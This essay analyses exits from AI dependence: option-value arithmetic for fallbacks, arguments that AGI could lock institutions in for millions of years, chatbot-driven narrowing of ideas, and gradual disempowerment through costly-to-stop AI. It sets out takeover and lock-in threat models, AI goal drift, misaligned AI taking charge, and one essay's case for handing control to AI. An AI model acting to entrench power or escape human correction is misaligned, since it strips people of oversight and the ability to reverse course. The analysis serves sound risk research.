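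Suppose a society can adopt a system either fully or with an exit. Full adoption yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Adoption with an exit yields only 8 per period, because staff have to keep practising and somebody has to maintain the old equipment. There is a 20% chance that the system turns harmful in the second period. If it does, the benefit for that period becomes a loss of 40, or 0 if people can leave.

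| | First period | Second period, system good (80%) | Second period, system harmful (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | 10 | 10 | −40 | 10 |
| Exit kept and used | 8 | 8 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Exit kept but not used | 8 | 8 | −40 | 6.4 |

Keeping the exit is better by 4.4 if people use it. If they pay for it but stay anyway, they do worse than if they had never had it.

The advantage comes from being able to wait and see. If people had to fix their plan for both periods at the start, the best plan with an exit would be to leave after the first period whatever happened, for a total of 8. That is less than the 10 from full adoption, so they would choose full adoption. The chance to learn first raises the value of the exit from 8 to 14.4, and the difference of 6.4 is its quasi-option value. (The total for an unused exit is also 6.4, but only by coincidence.)

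The answer changes if harm is less likely. With a probability of harm *p*, full adoption is worth 20 − 50*p* and adoption with a working exit is worth 16 − 8*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 4/42, or about 9.5%. Below that, full adoption is worth more, and the objection that fallbacks waste money is correct.

An exit may also fail when people try to use it. If the chance of harm is 20%, the exit has to work at least 45% of the time to be worth providing, and if the chance is 10%, it has to work 95% of the time. A fallback against an unlikely harm therefore needs more testing than one against a likely harm, although organisations may be tempted to test it less. By this measure, the Swedish banks' withdrawal points would not have been worth providing, since many of them would have turned most customers away.

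An exit often protects people other than the one who pays for it. If a shop bears 4 of the 40 in harm and its customers bear the rest, full adoption is worth 17.2 to the shop and keeping the exit is worth 14.4. The shop will therefore drop the exit, even though keeping it would be better overall. A government can require the shop to keep it, as Sweden and Norway do, or pay the shop at least 2.8 to do so, which is closer to what the Swedish banks wanted.

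The 20% probability and the harm of 40 are assumptions, and nobody knows the real values for AI. AI services are too new for anyone to have counted how often they turn harmful after years of use, so estimates of the probability are judgements. Nobody knows how often people would notice the harm in time, either. The example assumes that they always do, but a model that slowly gets worse at ranking patients might do most of its damage before anyone notices. The payoff of 0 for leaving is also uncertain because it depends on how much skill the staff still have by then, though an employer could measure that with a drill.

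The benefit of the system and the cost of the exit are easier to estimate. A clinic can add up what its AI triage service saves and what it pays for nurses to practise triage without it, then work out how likely harm would have to be to justify the expense. If the exit costs a fifth of the benefit, as in the example, the threshold is 9.5%. If it costs a twentieth, the threshold is about 2.5%.

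## AI-run institutions built to last: the lock-in argument

An exit is worth keeping only if people can still use it when they want to. Some writers think that advanced AI could let people build institutions that nobody could reform or overthrow for millions of years. Lock-in on the scale of a whole civilisation has never happened, so the case that it could happen rests almost entirely on argument.

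Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that somebody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human could. People could then store a detailed set of values without loss, and staff an institution with AI systems that pursue those values faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

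Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are confident about storing the values and about resisting disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful, because they can't identify and rule out every way a system's goals might change. They also find lock-in for millions of years more plausible than for trillions. A society could last millions of years on Earth without changing at all, but to last much longer it would have to move into space, where it might meet aliens.

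### Storing values without loss

Founders of institutions have only ever been able to leave written instructions. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an AI system could discuss hard cases at length with an institution's founders and later answer new questions much as they would have.

Such a system is a set of files, and storage sometimes fails. The remedy is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose each of three copies has a probability of 0.001 of becoming corrupt before the next check. The probability that a majority, at least two copies, becomes corrupt is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 0.000003. The table extends this example to more copies, with monthly checks.

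| Copies | Chance of a corrupt majority at each check | Average time until this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 83 years |
| 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 28,000 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 8.3 million years |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion | 2.4 billion years |

Seven copies take up seven times as much storage as one but last nearly 30 million times as long. More efficient codes give similar protection with less storage.

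These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If there is also a chance of 1 in 100,000 each month that something ruins all the copies at once, they will last at most about 8,300 years on average, however many there are. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest spreading the copies around the Earth, and eventually through space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. But distance doesn't protect against a faulty update, as the Windows crashes of July 2024 showed. The institution would have to update its copies a few at a time or not update them at all.

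### Keeping the AI workers faithful

Error correction keeps a file unchanged, but an AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its values. People's values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which experience can alter, and the values of AI systems may be similar.

Finnveden and colleagues propose that the institution should regularly reset its AI workers to a thoroughly tested state. For example, an institution that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction might have to rule on a device its founders did not foresee. An AI worker that had spent forty years among weapons engineers might have changed its view of such weapons, so the institution would start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know and ask whether the ban covers the device. It could brief several copies differently to check that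 the wording did not determine the answer. Other AI systems would supervise the workers and look for signs of changed goals. If a line of argument repeatedly destabilised the systems, the institution could forbid it, and in the extreme it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

All of this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version, because the AI systems would not have to be smarter than people, and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive checks. They think this version is probably solvable with enough time. They expect that if people build powerful AI without solving it, misaligned AI systems will end up in charge, rather than ordinary human politics returning.

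### What ended earlier regimes

Regimes have fallen for reasons that might not apply to an AI-run institution. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Leaders die and their successors want different things, whereas AI systems don't age. Ageing may matter less than this suggests, however, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would last only four years longer without it. New technologies spread new ideas, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism, but an institution that was already dominant could probably keep its lead. And governments fall when soldiers, police and workers stop obeying them, which would not threaten an institution that used loyal AI systems in all of those roles.

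Natural disasters would also be less of a threat to an AI-run institution. By one estimate, they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying human civilisation this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. An AI-run institution should do better, because germs can't infect it. It could also run on nuclear power or stored energy if an asteroid or a volcano filled the sky with dust.

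Dispersing the machinery, the usual cure for fragility, would thus remove most of the accidents that have rid people of bad governments. The Daejeon data centre centralised both control and machinery, whereas the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would centralise only control and disperse its machinery, so it need not be fragile. People living under it could not count on it to break down, as Forster's Machine did when nobody could mend it.

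The institution would still have to stop people from building weapons or a rival power. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI system to watch each person constantly. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 per person per year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the yearly cost per person would drop to about $2,400 within twenty years. Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

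Their main doubt here is about cybersecurity, which again raises the problem of shared failure. If power is highly centralised, a single hack might do worldwide damage, whereas in a more divided world the damage would be only local.

### From ten years to a million

The philosopher William MacAskill argues that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely and could begin within the lifetimes of people alive today. He wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) for the research organisation Forethought to answer the objection that the effects of anything people do now will fade over the very long run.

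MacAskill describes seven mechanisms that could prevent this, four of which would give people more control over the future. An AI system could enforce a constitution and settle disputes about its meaning, as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had intended. Rulers could live indefinitely, in their own bodies or as software. They could choose the preferences of the AI systems that came after them, and perhaps those of their children, so that nobody wanted to rebel. They could also fix their own beliefs so that no later evidence would change their minds.

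The other three mechanisms would reduce disruption. Once a society had invented nearly everything it could, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power. A single dominant power would have no rivals. And if defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each hold their territory forever, so lock-in doesn't require a world government.

None of these technologies has to be ready at the start, because of what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. It could use those years to secure the next twenty, those twenty to secure forty more, and so on. The point of no return may therefore come long before anyone knows how to make a regime permanent.

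If each period is twice as long as the one before, the government needs to survive 17 periods to pass a million years. With a 10% risk of losing power in each period, its chance of surviving all 17 is about one in six. If the risk starts at 10% but halves each period, the chance is 81%. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the risk falls. Many rulers have used their power to gain more, but none has kept the risk of losing it falling for centuries. MacAskill's argument relies on the new technologies to explain why a future ruler could do so.

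He also relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and expects it to turn one country's small lead into a decisive one. If AI develops at a similar pace in several countries, a single dominant power is less likely and the argument is weaker, though easy defence could still contribute to lock-in.

### What counts as lock-in

Researchers define lock-in differently. Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in from a certain moment if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are plausible afterwards. In earlier notes, from 2021, Riedel used a narrower definition, under which values are locked in if a single agency makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change. Formation Research, a small non-profit that works on lock-in risks, says a feature is locked in if it stays the same, within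 some margin of error, for a long time.

| Case | Finnveden and colleagues | Riedel's notes | Formation Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world ruler whose values never change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several countries that can't conquer one another, each with fixed values | Yes | No | Yes |
| A country that wins lasting dominance and rules out many futures, but whose own values keep changing | Yes | No | Probably not |

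Formation Research's definition is the easiest to measure, but it is broad enough to include the Great Wall of China. The organisation therefore adds that it is most concerned about features that are harmful, oppressive, long-lasting and widespread. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* includes turning points that the others leave out, but it does not specify how large a reduction in uncertainty has to be to count.

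Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress*, use "AI Lock-In" differently, to mean dependence on AI that leaves people without skills and vulnerable when the systems become unavailable. Their main fear is this loss of access, whereas Finnveden and colleagues are concerned with institutions that persist.

Formation Research lists enfeeblement from relying on AI among the ways lock-in could come about. It also lists an unintended concentration of power, in which so many people use an AI system that whoever controls the system controls them. A company that can change a chatbot's answers for hundreds of millions of people in one evening already has some of this power, though influencing what people read gives it much less power than controlling what they do would.

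*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in becomes possible because rulers, who have always depended on people, would no longer need them. The institution it describes would have the stronger army and no need for human work, so it would be just as hard to overthrow if every nurse and pilot had kept all their skills. The findings about endoscopists and pilots therefore neither support nor weaken the argument. Dependence on AI could still make such an institution easier to set up, since people who can't run courts or power stations without AI would find it hard to refuse the institution's terms.

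### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the danger and the remedy in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that living forever would not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet they often change their values greatly. Software doesn't die, but programmers keep changing it and it "consistently rots".

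*AGI and Lock-in*, which appeared shortly after Hanson wrote, answers part of his objection. An AI-run institution could restart an original copy of its AI, whereas a firm can't bring back its founder as she was on the first day. His remark about software is harder to answer. An institution's AI systems become less suited to a changing world if it never updates them, but their values may drift if it does. The institution can avoid this choice by stopping the world from changing, but only if it has no serious rivals, so one with competitors would find it much harder to keep its values fixed.

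Hanson also doubts that any one power would become so dominant, because he is sceptical that a single AI system could suddenly outgrow everyone else. Even if one power did become dominant, he expects it to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely outside threat to such an institution, but most of what worries them could happen within a billion years.

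Hanson's objection to the remedy matters more in practice. In his book, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity might debate its values for centuries before doing anything irreversible. He also suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such limits might cause the lock-in they are meant to prevent. MacAskill had already accepted part of this when he described a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

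Hanson concedes that competition may also make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central regulation would do it much faster. Neither writer has evidence about the speed of convergence. Unrestrained competition could let the most aggressive country win, while the risk with a global regulator is that anyone who captured it would control everything at once.

### Stability that people want

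Some things are worth making permanent. Finnveden and colleagues mention basic human rights, and point out that a society may need some stability to keep bad values from ever taking over. Copies, resets and constant testing could protect elections just as well as they could protect a dictator. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour institutions that resist all sources of change except those people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Formation Research suggests a permanent rule against banning criticism, so that people could always challenge anything else that had become fixed.

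Even a rule that protects democracy needs somebody to interpret it. If founders in 1900 had left an AI system to judge what counted as a fair election, in most countries it would have approved elections in which women couldn't vote. Setting up a permanent procedure for changing the rules is safer than fixing a particular outcome permanently, especially as keeping options open is valuable when people expect to learn more. But no procedure is neutral enough to remove the danger completely, because the founders also decide who can take part in it.

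### Do chatbots narrow people's ideas?

Researchers can't run an experiment on an institution that lasts a million years, but they can look for early signs of a more modest kind of lock-in, in which people's beliefs grow alike and then become hard to change. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that chatbots could cause this without any ruler or plan. AI companies train models on what people write, people pick up opinions from the models, and the companies then train new models on what those people write.

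In their mathematical model, an AI system and a group of people all try to estimate the same unknown number. The AI takes account of everyone's estimates and reports its answer. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their views, so they count the same evidence twice. The group becomes confident of a wrong answer whenever *n*λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where *n* is the number of people, λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI. With 100 people, this happens if both levels of trust are slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting someone else's estimate as much as one's own.

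Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger, so having hundreds of millions of users doesn't automatically make it easier for a chatbot to cross this threshold. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns from sources other than people.

To look for the effect in practice, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over about a year. They removed messages that seemed to come from automated programs, then used AI models to extract about 5.4 million concepts and a clustering program to arrange these in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their diversity score is 1 if the concepts in a set of messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. A score of 0.5 means the concepts all fit into a cluster of about 2,300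 concepts. The main tests covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in what people wrote to GPT-4 but rose in what they wrote to GPT-3.5. Both changes were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend changed direction when OpenAI's models were updated on the site. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on the date of an update suggests the update caused it. On their main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three updates they could study. The result for the last GPT-3.5 update is weak, though, because only two of their six measures showed a significant decline.

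A further test compared the heaviest users with their own earlier behaviour. Diversity declined after updates on all six measures, but the decline was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, a result at least this strong would occur 7% of the time if updates had no effect.

A feedback loop is only one possible explanation for the drop in diversity. People may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, or started using a new version for the tasks it did best. GPT-4 data are also missing for four months of the year. Each update changed many things about a model at once, so even if an update did reduce diversity, training on users' opinions may not be the reason. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and describe their evidence as preliminary. They also measured only what people typed, and someone who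 asks a chatbot about fewer moral questions may still hold the same views about all of them.

Studies of writing provide somewhat better evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more like each other. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), style tends to converge even when people use models from different companies, so switching supplier may not restore variety. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of the studies it reviews compare text by AI alone with text by people alone. Those studies can't show what happens when people write with AI's help. Similar prose also doesn't imply similar values. One analysis of 880,000 texts found that AI made the writing more uniform but left the core content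 the same.

AI companies could test the feedback loop properly by randomly assigning users different versions of a model and following them for months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run a similar trial using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such a trial should also follow people after they stop using the chatbot. If their ideas became as varied as before within a few weeks, the chatbot would have influenced them without causing lock-in.

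## Gradual dependence: systems too costly to switch off

People could become unable to leave an AI-run society that nobody designed through many ordinary decisions to save time or money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improves in small steps, no AI system tries to seize power and each one does what its owner asks. If it did, people would eventually have no real say over resources or events, and might not survive.

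Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, describe a similar process but concentrate on the growing cost of leaving. Together, the two papers suggest an argument with five premises:

1. Competition forces organisations to hand more work and more decisions to AI.
2. The people and arrangements that could replace the AI fall out of use.
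3. Stopping the AI therefore becomes more expensive.
4. As stopping becomes more expensive, people lose control over the AI.
5. Nothing pushes back strongly enough to reverse the process.

If any of these is false, the process stops or at least slows down.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that companies, governments and armies can't function without people's work and cooperation. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that needs soldiers can't treat their families too badly. People easily overlook this influence because no society has ever been without it.

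In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn wages and spend them. If AI did the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers.

People could still get richer for a while. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, but companies have less reason to care what workers want because workers receive a much smaller share of income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even though the economy is very rich.

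Governments might change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "rentier states", which live on oil or other income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work. Such states tend to listen to their citizens less. By contrast, the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

Oil states are a useful but limited comparison. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil. Established institutions may therefore survive when a state no longer depends on taxpayers. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive in a state that needs almost no people to run it.

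Culture is the hardest part of the argument to check. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competing to spread. In the past, a very harmful ideology weakened the communities that adopted it, which limited its spread. That limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an idea in circulation without human believers. Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users published their conversations with Sydney, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm and was spread mostly by people, so the example shows only that a pattern can pass from one model to another.

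### When one institution has to rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on its payments, so the government would gain power over them while they lost influence over it. If the state also policed AI-made propaganda, it would gain power over what people hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

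Companies can also use economic power to weaken the institutions meant to restrain them. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have a financial reason to resist some regulation, and would have more money to do so as their share of the economy grew.

*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a defence of the argument, uses "shell game" for the habit of relying on another institution to solve the problem. An economist may expect the state to solve it, while a political scientist expects culture to restrain the state. Each answer is reasonable but leaves out that all these institutions are coming to need people less at the same time.

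It matters whether institutions would all stop depending on people at the same time. Suppose AI replaces most office workers twenty years before it can replace police officers and soldiers. During those years the state would still need people, and voters could use that to secure shares in AI companies or a constitutional right to an income. As long as at least one institution still depends on people, its influence on the others can correct them as easily as it can distort them.

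Shares may not protect people for ever, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who started the industrial revolution rich and well connected but lost power to a new class of entrepreneurs.

### Does competition force organisations to delegate?

A company that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Employing people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules, while few such costs apply to AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the resulting pressure to automate could reinforce itself. AI systems might start by writing emails, then run projects, departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of work, other companies would need AI to keep up, and so would the people trying to supervise it.

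Hendrycks and colleagues warn that armed forces could become unable to do without AI, but they also advise governments to adopt AI-enabled weapons, because a country without them would be at a disadvantage. They want people to keep meaningful control over military command, which may be difficult if armed forces use AI because people are too slow.

Competition favours delegation only if the AI does the work well enough. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked on large projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since, so the figure is a poor guide to today's tools. The programmers' mistaken belief still suggests that managers might delegate even when competition doesn't require it.

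Many organisations also face little competition. A court doesn't lose its cases to a faster court, and a public hospital may be the only one in town. Where competition is strong, a regulator can impose the same cost on everyone. All US airlines must give their pilots simulator practice, so none can gain an advantage by skipping it.

No regulator has that power over countries. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size, and one limits AI and grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 5%. After 25 years, the second economy is about twice the size of the first. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the countries whose people have the least influence could become the most powerful. But 25 years is a long time to negotiate common limits, and the three-point difference in growth is an assumption.

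Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects countries to take different paths rather than follow one global trend. He thinks that the European Union's workers' rights and social insurance may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese government can control how quickly AI spreads. The European example weakens the premise more than the Chinese one, because a government that keeps AI firmly under control may still stop needing its citizens and could decide how much influence to leave them.

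### Do the alternatives disappear?

People may stop learning a skill before AI can replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Students avoid a profession they expect AI to take over, and employers stop training people for it, so AI becomes more necessary than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose a profession has 30,000 members who each work for 30 years, so that 1,000 join and 1,000 retire every year. If only 500 join each year for ten years because the other 500 expect AI to take the jobs, 25,000 members remain. If the AI then performs worse than expected, a return to 1,000 recruits a year won't close the gap, since 1,000 people are still retiring each year. Closing it would take ten years with 1,500 recruits a year, plus the time it takes to train them.

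Rohde explains why an organisation might not notice that it is losing skills. AI produces work that looks finished, so managers conclude that they have replaced the ability to do the work as well as the output. They hire fewer beginners, and experienced staff leave without passing on what they know. The organisation can maintain its normal output while losing the people who could get it through a crisis. Rohde builds this account from other people's research, mostly on software, and doesn't measure how often it happens. The account fits the hospital where radiotherapy planning improved on every official measure while specialists felt their intuition weakening.

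Kim and colleagues use "AI Lock-In" to mean harmful dependence, which they expect at three levels: individuals lose skills, societies lose the ability to function independently, and nations become vulnerable to failures of their infrastructure. They argue that people should prepare at each level before the dependence becomes entrenched, and warn that a geopolitical conflict could make the effects much worse.

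Individuals, professions and governments each have to preserve different parts of the ability to work without AI. A nurse can keep her own skill by triaging a few calls a month without AI, but she can't keep the nursing schools open to teach it. A profession can reserve training places and test its members without AI. Only a government is likely to pay for a national reserve of staff and equipment that no single hospital needs in an ordinary year. Individual effort can also give false comfort, since a few hundred skilled enthusiasts couldn't care for millions of patients if the AI systems failed.

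It is therefore plausible that alternatives decay if nobody maintains them, but the decay isn't automatic. Regulators have kept airline pilots practising for decades, although the results are imperfect. Decay is most plausible in work where nobody tests unaided skill and no outside group has its own reason to preserve it.

### Two days or sixty

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that economies will become so entangled with AI that switching it off would deprive people of their livelihoods. People would then be "passengers in an autonomous economy", even if they still had a way to switch it off. How much this matters depends largely on how quickly a replacement can take over.

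Suppose an AI system performs functions worth 50 million a day. Stopping it costs 100 million if a fallback can take over in two days, but 3 billion if the fallback needs sixty. An operator who weighs costs will therefore tolerate thirty times as much expected harm before stopping the system in the second case.

Now suppose engineers warn that the system may have a fault that would cause 10 billion in harm unless the operator stopped the system at once.

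| | Fallback ready in 2 days | Fallback ready in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping | 100 million | 3 billion |
| Operator stops if the chance of a fault is above | 1% | 30% |
| Choice if the chance is 10% | Stop | Carry on |
| Expected loss if the chance is 10% | 100 million | 1 billion |

The operator who carries on is acting reasonably. If one in ten such warnings is correct, stopping for all ten would cost 30 billion and prevent 10 billion in harm. The mistake was letting the fallback become so slow. In this example, a fast fallback is worth an average of 900 million per warning, including the false alarms.

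The table assumes that the operator bears all the costs. If it bears the full cost of stopping but only a tenth of the harm from a fault, both thresholds rise tenfold. With the fast fallback, it stops the system only when the fault is at least 10% likely to be real. With the slow one, it loses 3 billion by stopping and at most 1 billion by carrying on, so it keeps the system running even if it is certain the fault is real. A company that loses little revenue during an outage may instead stop too readily, because its customers bear most of the cost of stopping.

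A government could correct either mistake by taking the decision itself, but it would still face the full 3 billion. It might also face opposition from voters and companies that depend on the system. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", such as AI companies, their staff and the businesses that serve them, who would defend the technology because their incomes depended on it. Each year of dependence could therefore make stopping politically harder as well as more expensive.

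### An expensive switch is still a switch

Dependence on a system can be reversible even when the system is costly to switch off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegation from disempowerment. People who have delegated a task may still have the effective right to decide, other ways of getting the work done and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost their influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it.

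By this standard, neither operator in the example has permanently lost control. Both have the right to stop, and the one with the slow fallback would stop to prevent a harm of 5 billion that was sure to happen. But that operator has lost the ability to stop as a precaution, which is serious because early evidence of a dangerous fault is usually uncertain.

Dependence is much closer to irreversible when putting a fallback in place takes longer than people can survive without the function. A business can pay 3 billion over several years, but a city can't wait sixty days for food, and emergency patients can't wait at all. For these functions, the length of the gap matters more than the average daily loss of 50 million, because going without food deliveries is an inconvenience on the first day and a catastrophe by the thirtieth.

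The cost of stopping an AI system depends partly on how engineers design it, and doesn't have to rise with every new use of AI. A sixty-day gap that would otherwise cost 3 billion costs 300 million if only one of ten equally valuable functions has the fault and the operator can switch it off separately. If all ten must stop but the fallback restores service steadily over the sixty days instead of all at once at the end, the gap costs 1.5 billion. A competing supplier might take over in two days, though not if its model has the same fault. Where other AI systems remain safe to use, AI tutors might help people relearn the work.

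People can also correct a system without stopping it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which nobody could shut down without enormous cost. But societies have relied on electricity for about a century without losing control of it. Engineers can disconnect one district, hospitals have generators, and governments can order changes while the grid keeps running.

The comparison is less reassuring for an AI system that makes decisions, because being hard to switch off weakens control most when people can no longer check the system's work. Anyone can tell when the lights are off, and engineers can measure a voltage fault. If an AI system has ranked patients or allocated loans for twenty years, there may be nobody left who can judge whether it does this well. People could still order a change, but they might have to ask another AI system what to change and whether the change had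 worked.

Evidence from decisions to stop AI is limited. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that a central service can still be switched off, but stopping was easy because the model was new and had a close substitute. A pause in training or testing is even weaker evidence, because customers can keep using existing models. A proper test of the premise would be a decision to withdraw a service that hospitals or banks had relied on for years, with no similar model to replace it.

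A rival state might also suddenly disable AI systems that a country depends on too heavily to switch off itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, in extreme cases by attacking data centres. They suggest building the centres far from cities, which would protect city residents. But if the same centres also ran services for hospitals and banks, an attack would cut off those services wherever the centres were.

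### Will anyone push back?

Jedlička mainly objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out opposition, which disruptive technologies have often provoked. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

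He also points out that people respond to what they expect, not just to what has happened. If enough of them believe that AI will take their jobs, they may strike or vote for strict limits before it does. A warning about disempowerment could then help prevent it. But expectations can also speed up disempowerment, as when students abandon a profession because they think it has no future.

The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and regulation but expect them to become less effective. Strikers have little power if the employer can run the business without them, and a government with AI surveillance might stop a protest before it starts. Jedlička's own examples partly support this view. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had bargaining power because the studios still needed them.

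Opposition may therefore work only if it comes early. If so, the critics still need to show that people will act before employers and governments stop depending on them, and supporters of the argument still need to show that people will wait too long.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical online essay, suggests that people can respond to the problems as they emerge, because falling wages and tax revenue would be visible for years, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late. Its rough guess is that catastrophe through gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50% chance that humanity will cause its own extinction by gradually handing control to AI. Both figures are personal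 judgements, and the wide gap between them mostly reflects how little evidence there is.

Early warning signs would help only if people acted on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect any limit on AI to sacrifice some of its benefits, and companies to try harder to get round limits that sacrifice more. A rule that a person must approve every loan could leave an employee clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mainly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

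That judgement may be too pessimistic about some of their own proposals. They suggest taxing income from AI and using part of the money to subsidise human work in important sectors. Even a modest tax could pay for training places and regular practice without AI, which would shorten the time a fallback needs. A government can do this without predicting how capable AI will become or giving up much growth.

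One proposal is to measure human influence directly, for example through AI's share of the economy or the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Such figures could reveal a trend but wouldn't show whether people could reverse it. A regulator could test reversibility better by requiring a yearly drill and recording how many days it took to restore each essential function without AI. If the recovery time rose from two days to five and then to twelve, people would have a warning before a disaster.

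Slow adoption would leave more time for all this. Rohde notes that labour protections and welfare systems can slow the process in some countries, and organisations often take years to change how they work. But even a slow decline can remove an alternative, as it nearly did with cash in Sweden. Competition between AI suppliers makes it easier to leave one company, but it may also lead all of them to offer cheaper services that replace more people.

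### Would it be so bad to hand over control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether leaving decisions to AI is always bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI system might handle complicated problems better and give people more effective control over their lives, much as a patient benefits from a good surgeon. The essay warns that refusing to hand control to such a system could be a grave mistake.

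In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. He assumes a future AI system would act in people's best interests, and still considers the result a catastrophe. He compares it to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage their own affairs. People could insist on making their own choices and get worse results, or obey the AI and stop living as free adults. As they stopped deciding for themselves, they would lose the ability to think critically and even to care for one another.

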